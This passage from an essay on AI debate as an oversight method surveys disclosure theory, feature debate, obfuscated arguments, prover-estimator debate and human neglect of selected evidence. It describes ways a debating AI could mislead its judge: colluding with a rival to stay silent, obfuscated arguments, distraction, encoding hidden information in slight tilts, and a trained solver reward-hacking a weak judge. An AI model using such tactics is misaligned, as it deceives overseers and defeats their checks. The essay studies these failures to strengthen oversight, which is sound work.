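The jury's odds then equal the true odds and no longer depend on its prior. If p = 0.6 and each flip costs a thousandth of the stake, a jury whose prior is worth 2 heads and 8 tails will hear 142 heads and 88 tails, while a jury with the opposite prior will hear 136 heads and 94 tails. Both end with 144 heads and 96 tails, an estimate of 0.6. The litigants offset the bias but spend about 46% of the stake doing so.

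Froeb and Kobayashi's result depends on both litigants choosing to produce evidence. If the jury's prior is worth 200 heads and 50 tails, the plaintiff is satisfied with it and reports nothing. The defendant stops after reporting about 33 tails, which lowers the jury's estimate only from 0.80 to 0.71.

Rivalry can correct a biased prior more easily than a biased way of reading evidence. Botelho recounts a 2000 reply by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which the jury's bias multiplies the evidence, whereas Froeb and Kobayashi had the bias add to it. Competition does not remove a multiplying bias and can make it worse. For example, if a jury counts every head twice, the same reasoning about costs leads it to odds twice as high as the true ones.

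Unequal costs also break the result. If each flip costs the plaintiff twice as much as the defendant, the jury's odds are half their true value. If the coin lands heads with probability p = 0.6, the jury estimates 0.43 and wrongly concludes that the coin favours tails. Some evidence can be much harder to present than other evidence. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has done important work on ulcers but would have to put a patient through years of medical training to explain it.

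A universal judge that knew the costs could correct for this by doubling the odds, but it could not infer the costs from the evidence alone. With a prior equivalent to 2 heads and 8 tails, the jury in the unequal case hears about 71 heads and 90 tails. It would hear the same if p were 0.43 and both sides paid about 1.4 thousandths of the stake per flip. A judge with no other information about costs has to choose between these explanations by their prior weights. The litigants would also adapt to a judge who made such corrections. Botelho points out that once a court allows for one-sided reporting, a litigant may gain by revealing some unfavourable evidence.

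### When a silent prover may have nothing to show

Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing that the seller is informed. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows what happens without that knowledge, using the example of a professor negotiating a salary. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half the professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

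Professors with good news show it. Those with bad news stay silent, and the dean can't tell them apart from professors who have no news, so the dean pays every silent professor 50, the average across the two groups. The dean can't treat silence as proof of bad news, because most silent professors have no news. The prior now affects the final answer as well as how the dean reaches it. If 80% of professors had no news and 10% had each kind, the dean would pay silent professors about 57.

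The dean cannot do better by announcing a salary policy in advance. To get professors to admit bad news, he would have to pay them at least as much for it as for silence, although they are worth less. Hart and colleagues prove a general version. They assume a single prover with verifiable evidence who always wants a higher reward and can reveal everything it has. They also assume that the prover reveals everything when hiding some of it would bring no gain, and that the judge takes an unexpected full disclosure at face value. Then a judge who decides after seeing the evidence does as well as one who could commit to the best possible policy beforehand. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

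*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) strengthens the case for expecting this outcome by showing that, in all but exceptional games of this type, it is the only one that no group of provers with different evidence could profitably upset by changing their reports together. In the theorem of Hart and colleagues, however, the reward can be any number, whereas a judge in a debate may have only two verdicts to choose from. Jiang's *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020) shows that when the judge has finitely many options, an equilibrium of the kind Hart and colleagues describe may not exist.

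A rival colleague who knew the professor's record and wanted the salary kept low would produce the rejection letter. The dean would then pay 90 for good news, 30 for bad news and 60 when both the professor and the colleague stayed silent, and he would be right every time, whatever his prior. Without the rival, no salary policy could achieve this. This is perhaps the clearest argument that rivalry matters more than the judge's sophistication, since even a perfectly sophisticated judge needs the rival here.

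But the rival has to know what the professor knows. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) models an arbitrator who faces two opposed parties and cannot verify how much either of them knows. Shin writes that unravelling then "has no force". The arbitrator can still follow a simple rule, but the rule depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the prover who supports it has proof 90% of the time. If it is false, the opponent has proof 40% of the time. When neither prover shows proof, the silence counts against the supporter, who was more likely to have proof if right. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, so the odds are 6 to 1 against the claim.

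A universal judge need not be given these percentages and could try to learn them from a long series of debates. Of these debates, 45% would contain proof that the claim is true, 20% proof that it is false, and 35% no proof. But the same frequencies would also arise if 75% of claims were true, supporters had proof of 60% of true claims, and opponents had proof against 80% of false ones. The table compares the two explanations.

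| | Half of claims true | Three quarters of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the claim is true | 45% | 45% |
| Proof that the claim is false | 20% | 20% |
| Both provers silent | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that the claim is true after silence | 14% | 86% |

The two explanations predict the same transcripts but opposite verdicts. If nobody ever reveals the truth about the cases in which the provers have nothing to show, no number of debates will distinguish the explanations. Even with rival provers, the judge's verdict in those cases, and only those, then depends on which explanation its prior favours.

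### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey's model, which they call feature debate, is the formal model closest to a Bayesian judge of AI systems. The judge wants to know f(w), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features of the world w. The debaters, who both know w, give answers a₁ and a₂ and then reveal N features each, in a random order of speaking. If e is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit those features, the score of the first debater is

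|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater gets the negative of that. The interests are as opposed as they can be, but this is the judge that ignores selection.

Debaters who can reveal everything relevant on their own will give the true answer, and Kovařík and Carey ask what happens when they cannot. The most favourable case is a claim on which the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their weights then add up, and each debater reveals its N strongest:

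final log-odds = prior log-odds + N strongest weights for − N strongest weights against

The order of speaking makes no difference, and both debaters have the same single best answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, five facts favour a claim by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, and two facts count against it by 4 and 1 bits. The whole record favours the claim by 3 bits, or 8 to 1. If each debater may reveal only two facts, the judge hears 5 bits on each side and stays at even odds. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong arguments over a side with many weak ones.

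The prior also stays in the sum, so a judge who starts out 2 bits too favourable to the claim finishes 2 bits too favourable. Froeb and Kobayashi's litigants could offset a bias by producing more evidence, but a debater who has used up its N arguments cannot.

Most theorems in the economics of disclosure avoid this difficulty by assuming normality, which means that a party can present all its evidence. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) explain normality as the absence of costs and time limits. Milgrom, however, analysed a buyer who can take in only k facts. The seller shows the k most favourable facts, and the buyer presumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown.

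A universal judge could use the same reasoning in the example with seven facts. The supporter's weakest shown fact was worth 2 bits and the opponent's was worth 1, so hidden support could be stronger than hidden opposition. The judge would lean towards the claim, which is the right direction. How far it leaned would depend on how many hidden facts it expected on each side, based on its prior or earlier debates.

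Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which feature debate fails badly. In an unfair debate, one side needs more arguments than the other. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each debater may reveal two, and the question is whether features 1 to 4 are all 1, which they are. The honest debater reveals two of them, and the opponent reveals two irrelevant features. The judge then gives the true answer a probability of 1/4, so the opponent wins by answering 0.

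A judge who considers the opponent's motives does much better here. Showing a single 0 among the four features would have won the opponent the debate, but the opponent did not show one. Of the 16 possible settings of the features, 11 contain at least two 1s, which the honest debater needed for its display, and only one of those is all 1s. The odds before the opponent's reply are therefore 10 to 1 against the true answer. If the judge thinks that an opponent with a 0 to show would overlook it 1% of the time, the irrelevant reply multiplies the odds of the true answer by 100, making them 10 to 1 in favour.

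The rescue depends on how much the judge trusts the opponent's competence. If the question concerned 20 features and each debater could reveal ten, the same 1% chance that the opponent overlooks a winning argument would leave the odds at about 6,000 to 1 against the truth. To think the true answer more likely than not, the judge would have to believe that the opponent makes this mistake less than about once in 600,000 debates.

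In an unstable debate, such as one over whether an odd number of features have the value 1, the answer stays open until the last relevant feature is revealed. While any relevant feature is hidden, Kovařík and Carey's judge stays at 50% or, if it expects most features to be 0, swings from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other each time a 1 is revealed. If each debater can reveal N features and N + 1 matter, an honest debater can reveal N of them, and the opponent has to stall, because revealing the last one would settle the question. A universal judge could notice the stalling and infer the right answer. If more than 2N features matter, the two debaters together cannot settle the question. A dishonest debater can then argue just as an honest one would, so the universal judge is also left at 50%.

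Kovařík and Carey's third difficulty is distraction. A dishonest debater reveals a rare problem that would make the true answer false unless an equally rare fix is also present. The fix is present, but the honest debater must spend a turn revealing it, or many turns if it has several parts. If time runs out first, the judge concludes that the true answer is false. A debater with a sound objection loses nothing by raising it early, because the other side has no good answer to it. A debater who expects the other side to have a good answer would rather wait until the last turn. A universal judge could therefore learn from earlier debates to discount late objections, provided it found out afterwards which were sound.

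Designers can look for such failures without knowing the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove that the largest possible error in a feature debate is at least half the gap between the outcomes of the two speaking orders. If the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But a debate can also fail when speaking order makes no difference, as in the example with seven facts, where the judge was off by 3 bits.

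Limiting the number of arguments does less harm when the judge knows that most features matter little. In another version of the game, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the i-th feature can change the answer by at most 2⁻ⁱ. Honest debaters can concentrate on the features that matter most. Kovařík and Carey show that the error is at most 1/16 after 16 arguments per side and at most about 1/1,000 after 100. This guarantee holds for every world and does not depend on a theory of the opponent's motives, so it supports the view that a designer can gain more by choosing the right question than by improving the judge.

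### Facts that both sides would rather hide

All these results lose their force if the provers share an interest in silence. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters whose rewards are not strictly opposed may settle on "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". For example, two drug companies competing for the same contract may both keep quiet about a side effect that their products share, because neither wants the regulator to know about it.

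The form of the debate can help when real opponents are available. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways a manager might consult informed agents. In its model, questioning agents with opposed interests one after another in public is the only arrangement that is efficient, resists collusion and uses no more consultation than necessary. The manager needs no mediator and does not have to commit to a policy in advance. The two drug companies do not meet the central condition of opposed interests, because their interests coincide on the side effect.

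Scepticism can partly replace the missing opponent. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the drugs have the side effect, and assumes the companies would have published a clean test result if they had one. The companies are then certain to stay silent if the side effect exists, and otherwise stay silent only if they never ran the test. If the regulator is 95% sure they ran it, silence multiplies the odds of a side effect by 20 and raises its probability to 69%. If the regulator is only 50% sure, silence raises it to 18%.

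A universal judge would make this calculation without prompting, but it would need a source for the 95% or the 50%. Records of how similar companies behaved would help. So would requiring companies to register each test before they run it, because the regulator could then look up whether the test took place instead of relying on a prior.

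## The case that the judge's limited reasoning is the real problem

Suppose one AI system submits a large change to a company's software and a second reviews it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes how they might debate whether the code works. The reviewer names a function that returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function and defends it. The reviewer objects to one step, a call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can settle that by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

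A universal judge would need very little of this exchange. Given the code, it could trace every function on every input by itself. It would still have to find out which version of the library the company runs, because it could not work that out by reasoning alone. In general, a judge with unlimited computation needs the provers' data but not their reasoning, though it might learn something from their choice of arguments.

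Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, see provers (the debaters) as useful mainly because they can guide a weak judge through a problem too big for it to solve alone. On this view, a model that gives the judge unlimited computation leaves out the main difficulty debate is meant to address.

### Deciding more than the judge can compute

The founding result is a theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in their 2018 proposal. Its judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems that such an algorithm can solve alone form the class P. If a prover may show it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If an opponent may reply, the judge can handle claims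 of the form "there is a move that works against every answer". Each further turn adds another layer:

the claim is true if, for some x₀, for every x₁, for some x₂, and so on, the judge accepts (question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows how to write any PSPACE problem in the form above. The judge only has to evaluate the last part, after the provers have filled in the x's.

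Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting primes. Suppose a prover claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The prover must state how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so if the prover's two counts add up to its total, at least one is false. The opponent points to a false one, and the prover splits that half the same way. After 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has checked 20 additions and tested one number. Counting the primes among all numbers of up to 2,048 bits takes 2,048 halvings by debate, but roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ steps by the fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite.

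The judge in this theorem has the whole question from the start, and the provers add no facts about the world. An unlimited judge could count the primes itself and would be just as accurate without provers. The theorem therefore concerns only how much reasoning a debate can save the judge. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes perfect play, so the opponent must always know which half contains the error.

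### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 with people in every role. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, and one of the debaters defended a wrong answer. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes.

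Informal debates did not reach that standard, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed the meaning of a word. The team therefore made the debaters narrow each round to one disputed claim and let them cross-examine earlier copies of each other, which could not coordinate their answers. In theory, with provers with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which covers claims whose proofs are exponentially long, provided each step is easy to check.

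One tactic still worked after these repairs. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call it an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest prover can claim that it is prime and give two reasons: it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false. If an opponent could always tell which, they could find a factor by repeating the procedure with different values of X, so a real opponent cannot always tell.

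Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on factoring. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. To build one, the prover starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the prover's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The prover supports that subclaim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

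Checking random steps barely helps the judge. Suppose an honest argument has 1,024 sound steps, while an obfuscated one has 1,023 sound steps and one false one. A randomly chosen step always passes inspection in the honest argument and passes with probability 0.999 in the obfuscated one, so a pass hardly changes the odds. The judge must see 922 different steps pass, about 90% of the argument, before the evidence favours honesty by 10 to 1.

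If the provers are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA, which have short proofs that a fast algorithm, possibly using random numbers, can check. Barnes and Christiano, who reach this conclusion, think the class leaves out many things experts know. Long experience may justify a physicist's 90% confidence in a claim, even if the physicist can't write out steps that a layperson could verify. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, less than half of the tree contained about 30 subclaims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the final subclaims to decide for the honest side. AI systems may face the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even when the form an AI can judge is short.

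None of this would affect a universal judge, which could check all 1,024 steps or factor the number. Obfuscation exists only because the judge and the provers have limited computation, so a theory of ideal judging cannot represent it.

### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. An estimator takes the opponent's place and only has to state how probable each part of the argument is. At the start, the prover answers the question and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

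1. The prover declares the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true (1) or false (0). It compares this with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
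5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. The prover also receives a small opening reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims that must all be true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can call the conclusion false and give each subclaim a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a subclaim and declares 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. Declaring 90% too high also gains nothing on average, so the estimator can defend itself without finding the flaw.

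The difficulty is that a dishonest estimator can treat a sound argument in the same way. If all ten subclaims are true, it can still insist that one of them, it doesn't know which, is false. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 0.1 about each part, so the prover has little to expose. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

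chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim

The argument with ten necessary subclaims has ρ = 10. *Avoiding Obfuscation* contrasts such arguments with the claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies support it, an estimator has to overturn 10 of the 40 to remove the majority. If it spreads its doubts evenly, it must doubt each of the 40 by 25%. That gives ρ = 4, and the prover can expose errors of this size much more easily.

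The theorem has two parts. If the argument is stable and the honest prover can answer every subclaim, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that ensures

prover's average payoff ≤ (share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. If η is small enough, a prover that earns the honest payoff must be answering nearly all questions correctly. This second part does not require stability, so a prover with a true claim but only fragile arguments for it will lose, and the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims.

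Stability also reduces the amount of training needed. Suppose each claim splits into ten subclaims and there are five levels. If opponents in an ordinary debate challenge subclaims at random, it takes about 10⁵ = 100,000 debates to expose a single hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate takes on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000.

The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The theorem treats q as a small constant. It also proves that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the procedure in the proof requires the true answers and exponential time. UK AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable and has asked for a proof or a counterexample. It adds that most real computations have at least one unstable point, such as spelling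 out what the question means.

A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem. The 2025 version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, while the new version uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

### When one prover is enough

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and they question whether designers can count on that. They study a single prover that runs a long computation with the help of an oracle. The oracle, which could be a human expert or the web, answers questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. The judge may consult it too, but only rarely.

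One prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then rely on spot checks. Suppose the computation uses a million answers and its result stays the same if up to 1% are wrong. A prover who wants to change the result must falsify more than 10,000 answers, and 300 random checks would miss all of the false ones only about 5% of the time. The full protocol must also ensure that the prover asked the right questions and cannot change its record after seeing which answers the judge will check. In the most efficient version, the number of checks grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of answers that can be wrong without changing the result.

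Chen and colleagues also allow computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, and in this case the judge needs to consult the oracle only once.

Chen and colleagues use an earlier proof to explain why no single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the million answers are "yes", and the answers follow no pattern. Changing any one answer changes the result, so the judge would have to check nearly all of them. Unlimited computation wouldn't help, because the judge lacks data. A rival who knew the answers could name the false one, and the judge would only have to check that one. In this case, rivalry saves work even for a universal judge, as long as each answer takes a lot of work to obtain.

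Prover-estimator debate and the single-prover protocols both favour conclusions that can survive some errors, but they place different demands on the prover. Chen and colleagues' prover carries out the entire computation, including every call to the oracle. Prover-estimator debate is for arguments too long for that, and its prover unfolds only one line of subclaims.

### True statements chosen for another purpose

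All these theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that many different sets of true statements can support the same verdict, and that a prover may choose among them for its own reasons. For example, a prover defending a safe drug could cite only sound trials that also make a rival company look careless. The verdict on the drug would be correct, but the judge might also form an opinion of the rival that nobody had asked for.

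Holland and colleagues give a formal example of a debate in which a prover reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so the prover can tilt its reports slightly to carry information about some hidden matter. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the tilt, so a prover that halves its tilt can convey the same amount in four times as many rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examiner compare reports over a stretch of rounds and look for a persistent tilt, which gives the judge more work.

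Whether this does harm depends on the judge's reasoning. Holland and colleagues measure how much information about the hidden matter the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it or reads it correctly. A judge that knew the prover's selection rule would learn something true, but one that took the statements at face value could come to believe something false while deciding the original question correctly.

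### Evidence that may share a source

A judge can also misread true evidence by counting the same data more than once. Suppose a report is favourable 75% of the time if a claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. Five independent favourable reports support the claim by 243 to 1, while five that all repeat one set of data support it by 3 to 1. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the five reports share their data, they support the claim by only about 11 to 1.

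The universal judge automatically considers that the reports may have a common source, because its hypotheses include programs in which they do. A limited judge cannot consider every possibility. Even if each report had exactly one source, 20 reports could share sources in about 52 trillion ways.

Prover-estimator debate does not remove the difficulty. Its corrected definition of stability covers errors correlated in any way, but it treats as given how the subclaims bear on the main claim. A debate may confirm that forty studies each report that a drug works, but if the studies all used the same contaminated samples, the drug may still be useless.

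UK AISI asks how anyone can determine in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and whether debates could settle that question too. It notes that asking more people may not help, because human biases persist over time and across judges. It also asks whether more Bayesian methods of oversight could work with weaker assumptions about independence.

### How people read selected evidence

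Complexity theorists usually assume that a weak judge performs the easy steps correctly. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested people on a very easy step. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and each participant had to estimate their average. The participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

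In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The 74 people in this group gave a mean estimate of 119. Another 38 people received the same information, but with a 70 on the screen for each missing number, and their mean estimate was 110.

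Enke placed each answer on a scale where 0 is the Bayesian estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. Hiding some of the numbers moved answers up this scale by 0.4 to 0.6 on average. That average mixes two types of participants. Across the main version and two variants, 60% of participants most often gave either the Bayesian answer or one that ignored the missing numbers.

Further experiments suggest that most of those who went wrong never thought about what was missing. In one comparison, every missing number had to be a 70, but some people saw four 130s while others saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Seeing the varied numbers raised neglect by 0.2 to 0.3, although the missing ones were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. The people who went wrong behaved like a judge with no hypothesis in which selection matters, and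 the reminder was enough to give many of them such a hypothesis, so a shortage of computing power does not fully describe their mistake.

Jin, Luca and Martin, in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), tested a game much like the one with the seller whose quality runs from 1 to 5. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. If unravelling were complete, silence would always mean 1.

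In the 2018 revision of the paper, which reports on 324 participants, senders with a 4 or 5 revealed their number about 95% of the time, but those with a 2 revealed it only 44.5% of the time. When the sender was silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3. The average hidden number was about 1.7, based on the rates at which senders revealed each number, so receivers were too trusting, and guessed about half a point too high. They would also have been wrong to guess 1 with certainty, because many senders with a 2 were silent. A sender with a 2 did better on average by hiding it.

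Some participants learned the actual number after every round, and they improved with experience. Their average guess after silence was 1.9, and by the end their behaviour had converged on the theoretical prediction. Participants who had received no feedback did not converge in this way when, near the end of the session, they saw overall statistics about what senders had revealed. In the 2021 published version, Jin and colleagues conclude that many receivers are not sceptical enough without repeated feedback. Enke found no improvement from feedback, but his participants had feedback on only six tasks before the ones he measured.

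A judge may neglect selection more when the debaters are more skilful. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied people who learned about investments from other investors' outcomes. They also found strong neglect of selection, which was more severe when the other investors were more sophisticated.

### A language model as the judge

AI judges have weaknesses too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and was not itself trained. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique by a copy of the model being trained, and that copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers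 used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and training on the correct answers. More importantly, the judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Without one, the solver learned later in training to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

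This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues then imposed limits of up to 150 words. They think debate training will probably produce this kind of exploitation by default unless designers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that short critiques may leave out useful explanations.

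The experiment tests criticism of reasoning on problems that contain everything needed to solve them, so all the judge's mistakes come from its own limits. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the complexity theorists' view, but it cannot show how a model judge would treat a prover that withholds facts.

### What an upper bound can still do

Defenders of the universal judge can accept these findings and still want to know what a perfect reasoner would conclude. Enke could measure neglect only because he knew the Bayesian estimate was 110. A perfect reasoner's accuracy is also an upper bound, which shows where better reasoning cannot help. With the lone coin prover, for example, even an ideal judge is wrong 41% of the time.

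The bound is much less useful when the evidence is complete. On the mathematics problems, an unlimited judge would be right with or without a critic and under any word limit, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer one training method to another. Likewise, a perfect reasoner would do equally well in either of Enke's two groups, whether the screen showed the 70s or left them out, but real people were off by about 9 points when it left them out. A designer who looked only at the ideal judge would miss that showing the 70s, which takes almost no effort, makes real people more accurate.

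Prover-estimator debate suggests a way to use an ideal standard with limited judges. Its estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover, with its own limited computation, cannot distinguish from the truth on average. UK AISI's weaker goal for Bayesian methods has the same form, in that a real judge has to imitate the ideal judge's probabilities.

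## Does the judge learn whether the claim is true, or only what the provers will say?

Imitating the ideal judge is worthwhile only if that judge's own probabilities for the claim are accurate. The theorems in its favour limit its errors in predicting the next bit of the transcript, so they cover the verdict only if someone adds the true answer after each debate, which often doesn't happen. For example, a regulator approves a drug on a company's evidence, and the transcript continues with the company's application for another drug, without recording whether the claim about the first was true. A judge in this position can learn to predict almost perfectly what provers will show it and still be wrong about the claim.

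### Two explanations of the same transcript

Suppose a prover flips a coin many times where the judge cannot see, and shows it some or all of the results. The claim is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two hypotheses describe the coin and the prover together:

- The claim is true, and the prover shows every flip.
- The claim is false, because the coin is fair. The prover shows every head but only a quarter of the tails, chosen at random.

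If the coin is biased, 80% of the flips shown are heads. If it is fair, 800 flips give about 400 heads, all of which the judge sees, and about 400 tails, of which it sees 100. Again 80% of the flips shown are heads. In both cases each flip shown is independent of the others, so the two hypotheses give every transcript x the same probability. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after x = prior odds × P(x | biased coin, all shown) / P(x | fair coin, tails hidden) = prior odds × 1

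The judge's odds on the claim stay the same however many flips it sees. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes 3 bits more to describe, the odds stay at 8 to 1 for the claim. The judge still correctly predicts that 80% of the next flips will be heads. But if the coin is fair, it will always give a false claim a probability of 89%. None of the theorems rules this out, because the mistake counts as one squared error of 0.79 if somebody records the verdict, and is not counted otherwise.

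A rival who had seen the flips could end the deadlock by showing the missing tails. But the transcript would also look like this if the coin were fair, the tails were hidden and the rival had seen none of the flips.

Economists call this an identification problem. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who see the same signals but are unsure how the signals relate to the fact they want to learn. The statistician Leonard Savage had held that a Bayesian who does not rule out the truth will eventually learn it if the signals are informative. In the coin example, the signals are not informative about the claim. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that two people can agree on the frequency of all future signals without agreeing on the underlying fact. Economists judging a policy, for instance, want to know what it will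 do, which is different from knowing what other researchers will estimate.

### When opinions merge

The judge does much better with claims about the transcript itself. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two observers who start with different probabilities and watch the same data for ever. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a full statement and proof. Suppose the first observer's probabilities are the true ones, and the second gives some probability to everything that the first considers possible. Then, with probability 1,

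largest gap between their probabilities for any future event, given the data so far → 0

Let the first observer be somebody who knows μ, the true description of the world and the provers, and let the second be the universal judge. Dominance supplies the condition, because the judge gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. This is the theorem from which Sterkenburg derives the convergence of Bayesian mixtures. (Some programs stop printing, so the exact version for M treats stopping as a third symbol beside 0 and 1.)

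The proof depends on how the ratio μ(x) / M(x) changes as the transcript grows. Under the judge's own probabilities, the ratio's expected next value always equals its present value. A positive quantity with this property converges to a limit, and the limit is above zero when the data come from μ. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, hardly any future data can favour either μ or M over the other, so the two must give the future nearly the same probabilities.

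The theorem's "any future event" includes claims that no finite transcript settles, such as "in the long run, more than 70% of the flips this prover shows will be heads". The judge's probability for such a claim goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem does not apply to the claim that the coin itself favours heads, because that claim is about flips the judge may never see.

Agreement about the distant future can also come much later than agreement about the next observation. QuantEcon simulated two agents who watched a coin that landed heads 65% of the time. One began by expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip were about one percentage point apart, but they still differed by 23 points on some statements about the long run. The theorem does not strictly cover this simulation, because both agents gave zero probability to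 a bias of exactly 65%. A universal judge would give that bias some probability, because 0.65 has a short description.

Without the condition on what each observer considers possible, opinions may never merge. If one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and another is certain that the figure is 40%, no data will change either opinion.

### Claims that somebody checks

In some fields, the truth about a claim becomes known. Side effects that appear within a year of taking a drug end up in regulators' records, so the bounds on log-loss and expected error apply to the judge's forecasts of those records. Effects that take thirty years to appear may never be recorded, and the drug company knows how long each effect takes to appear.

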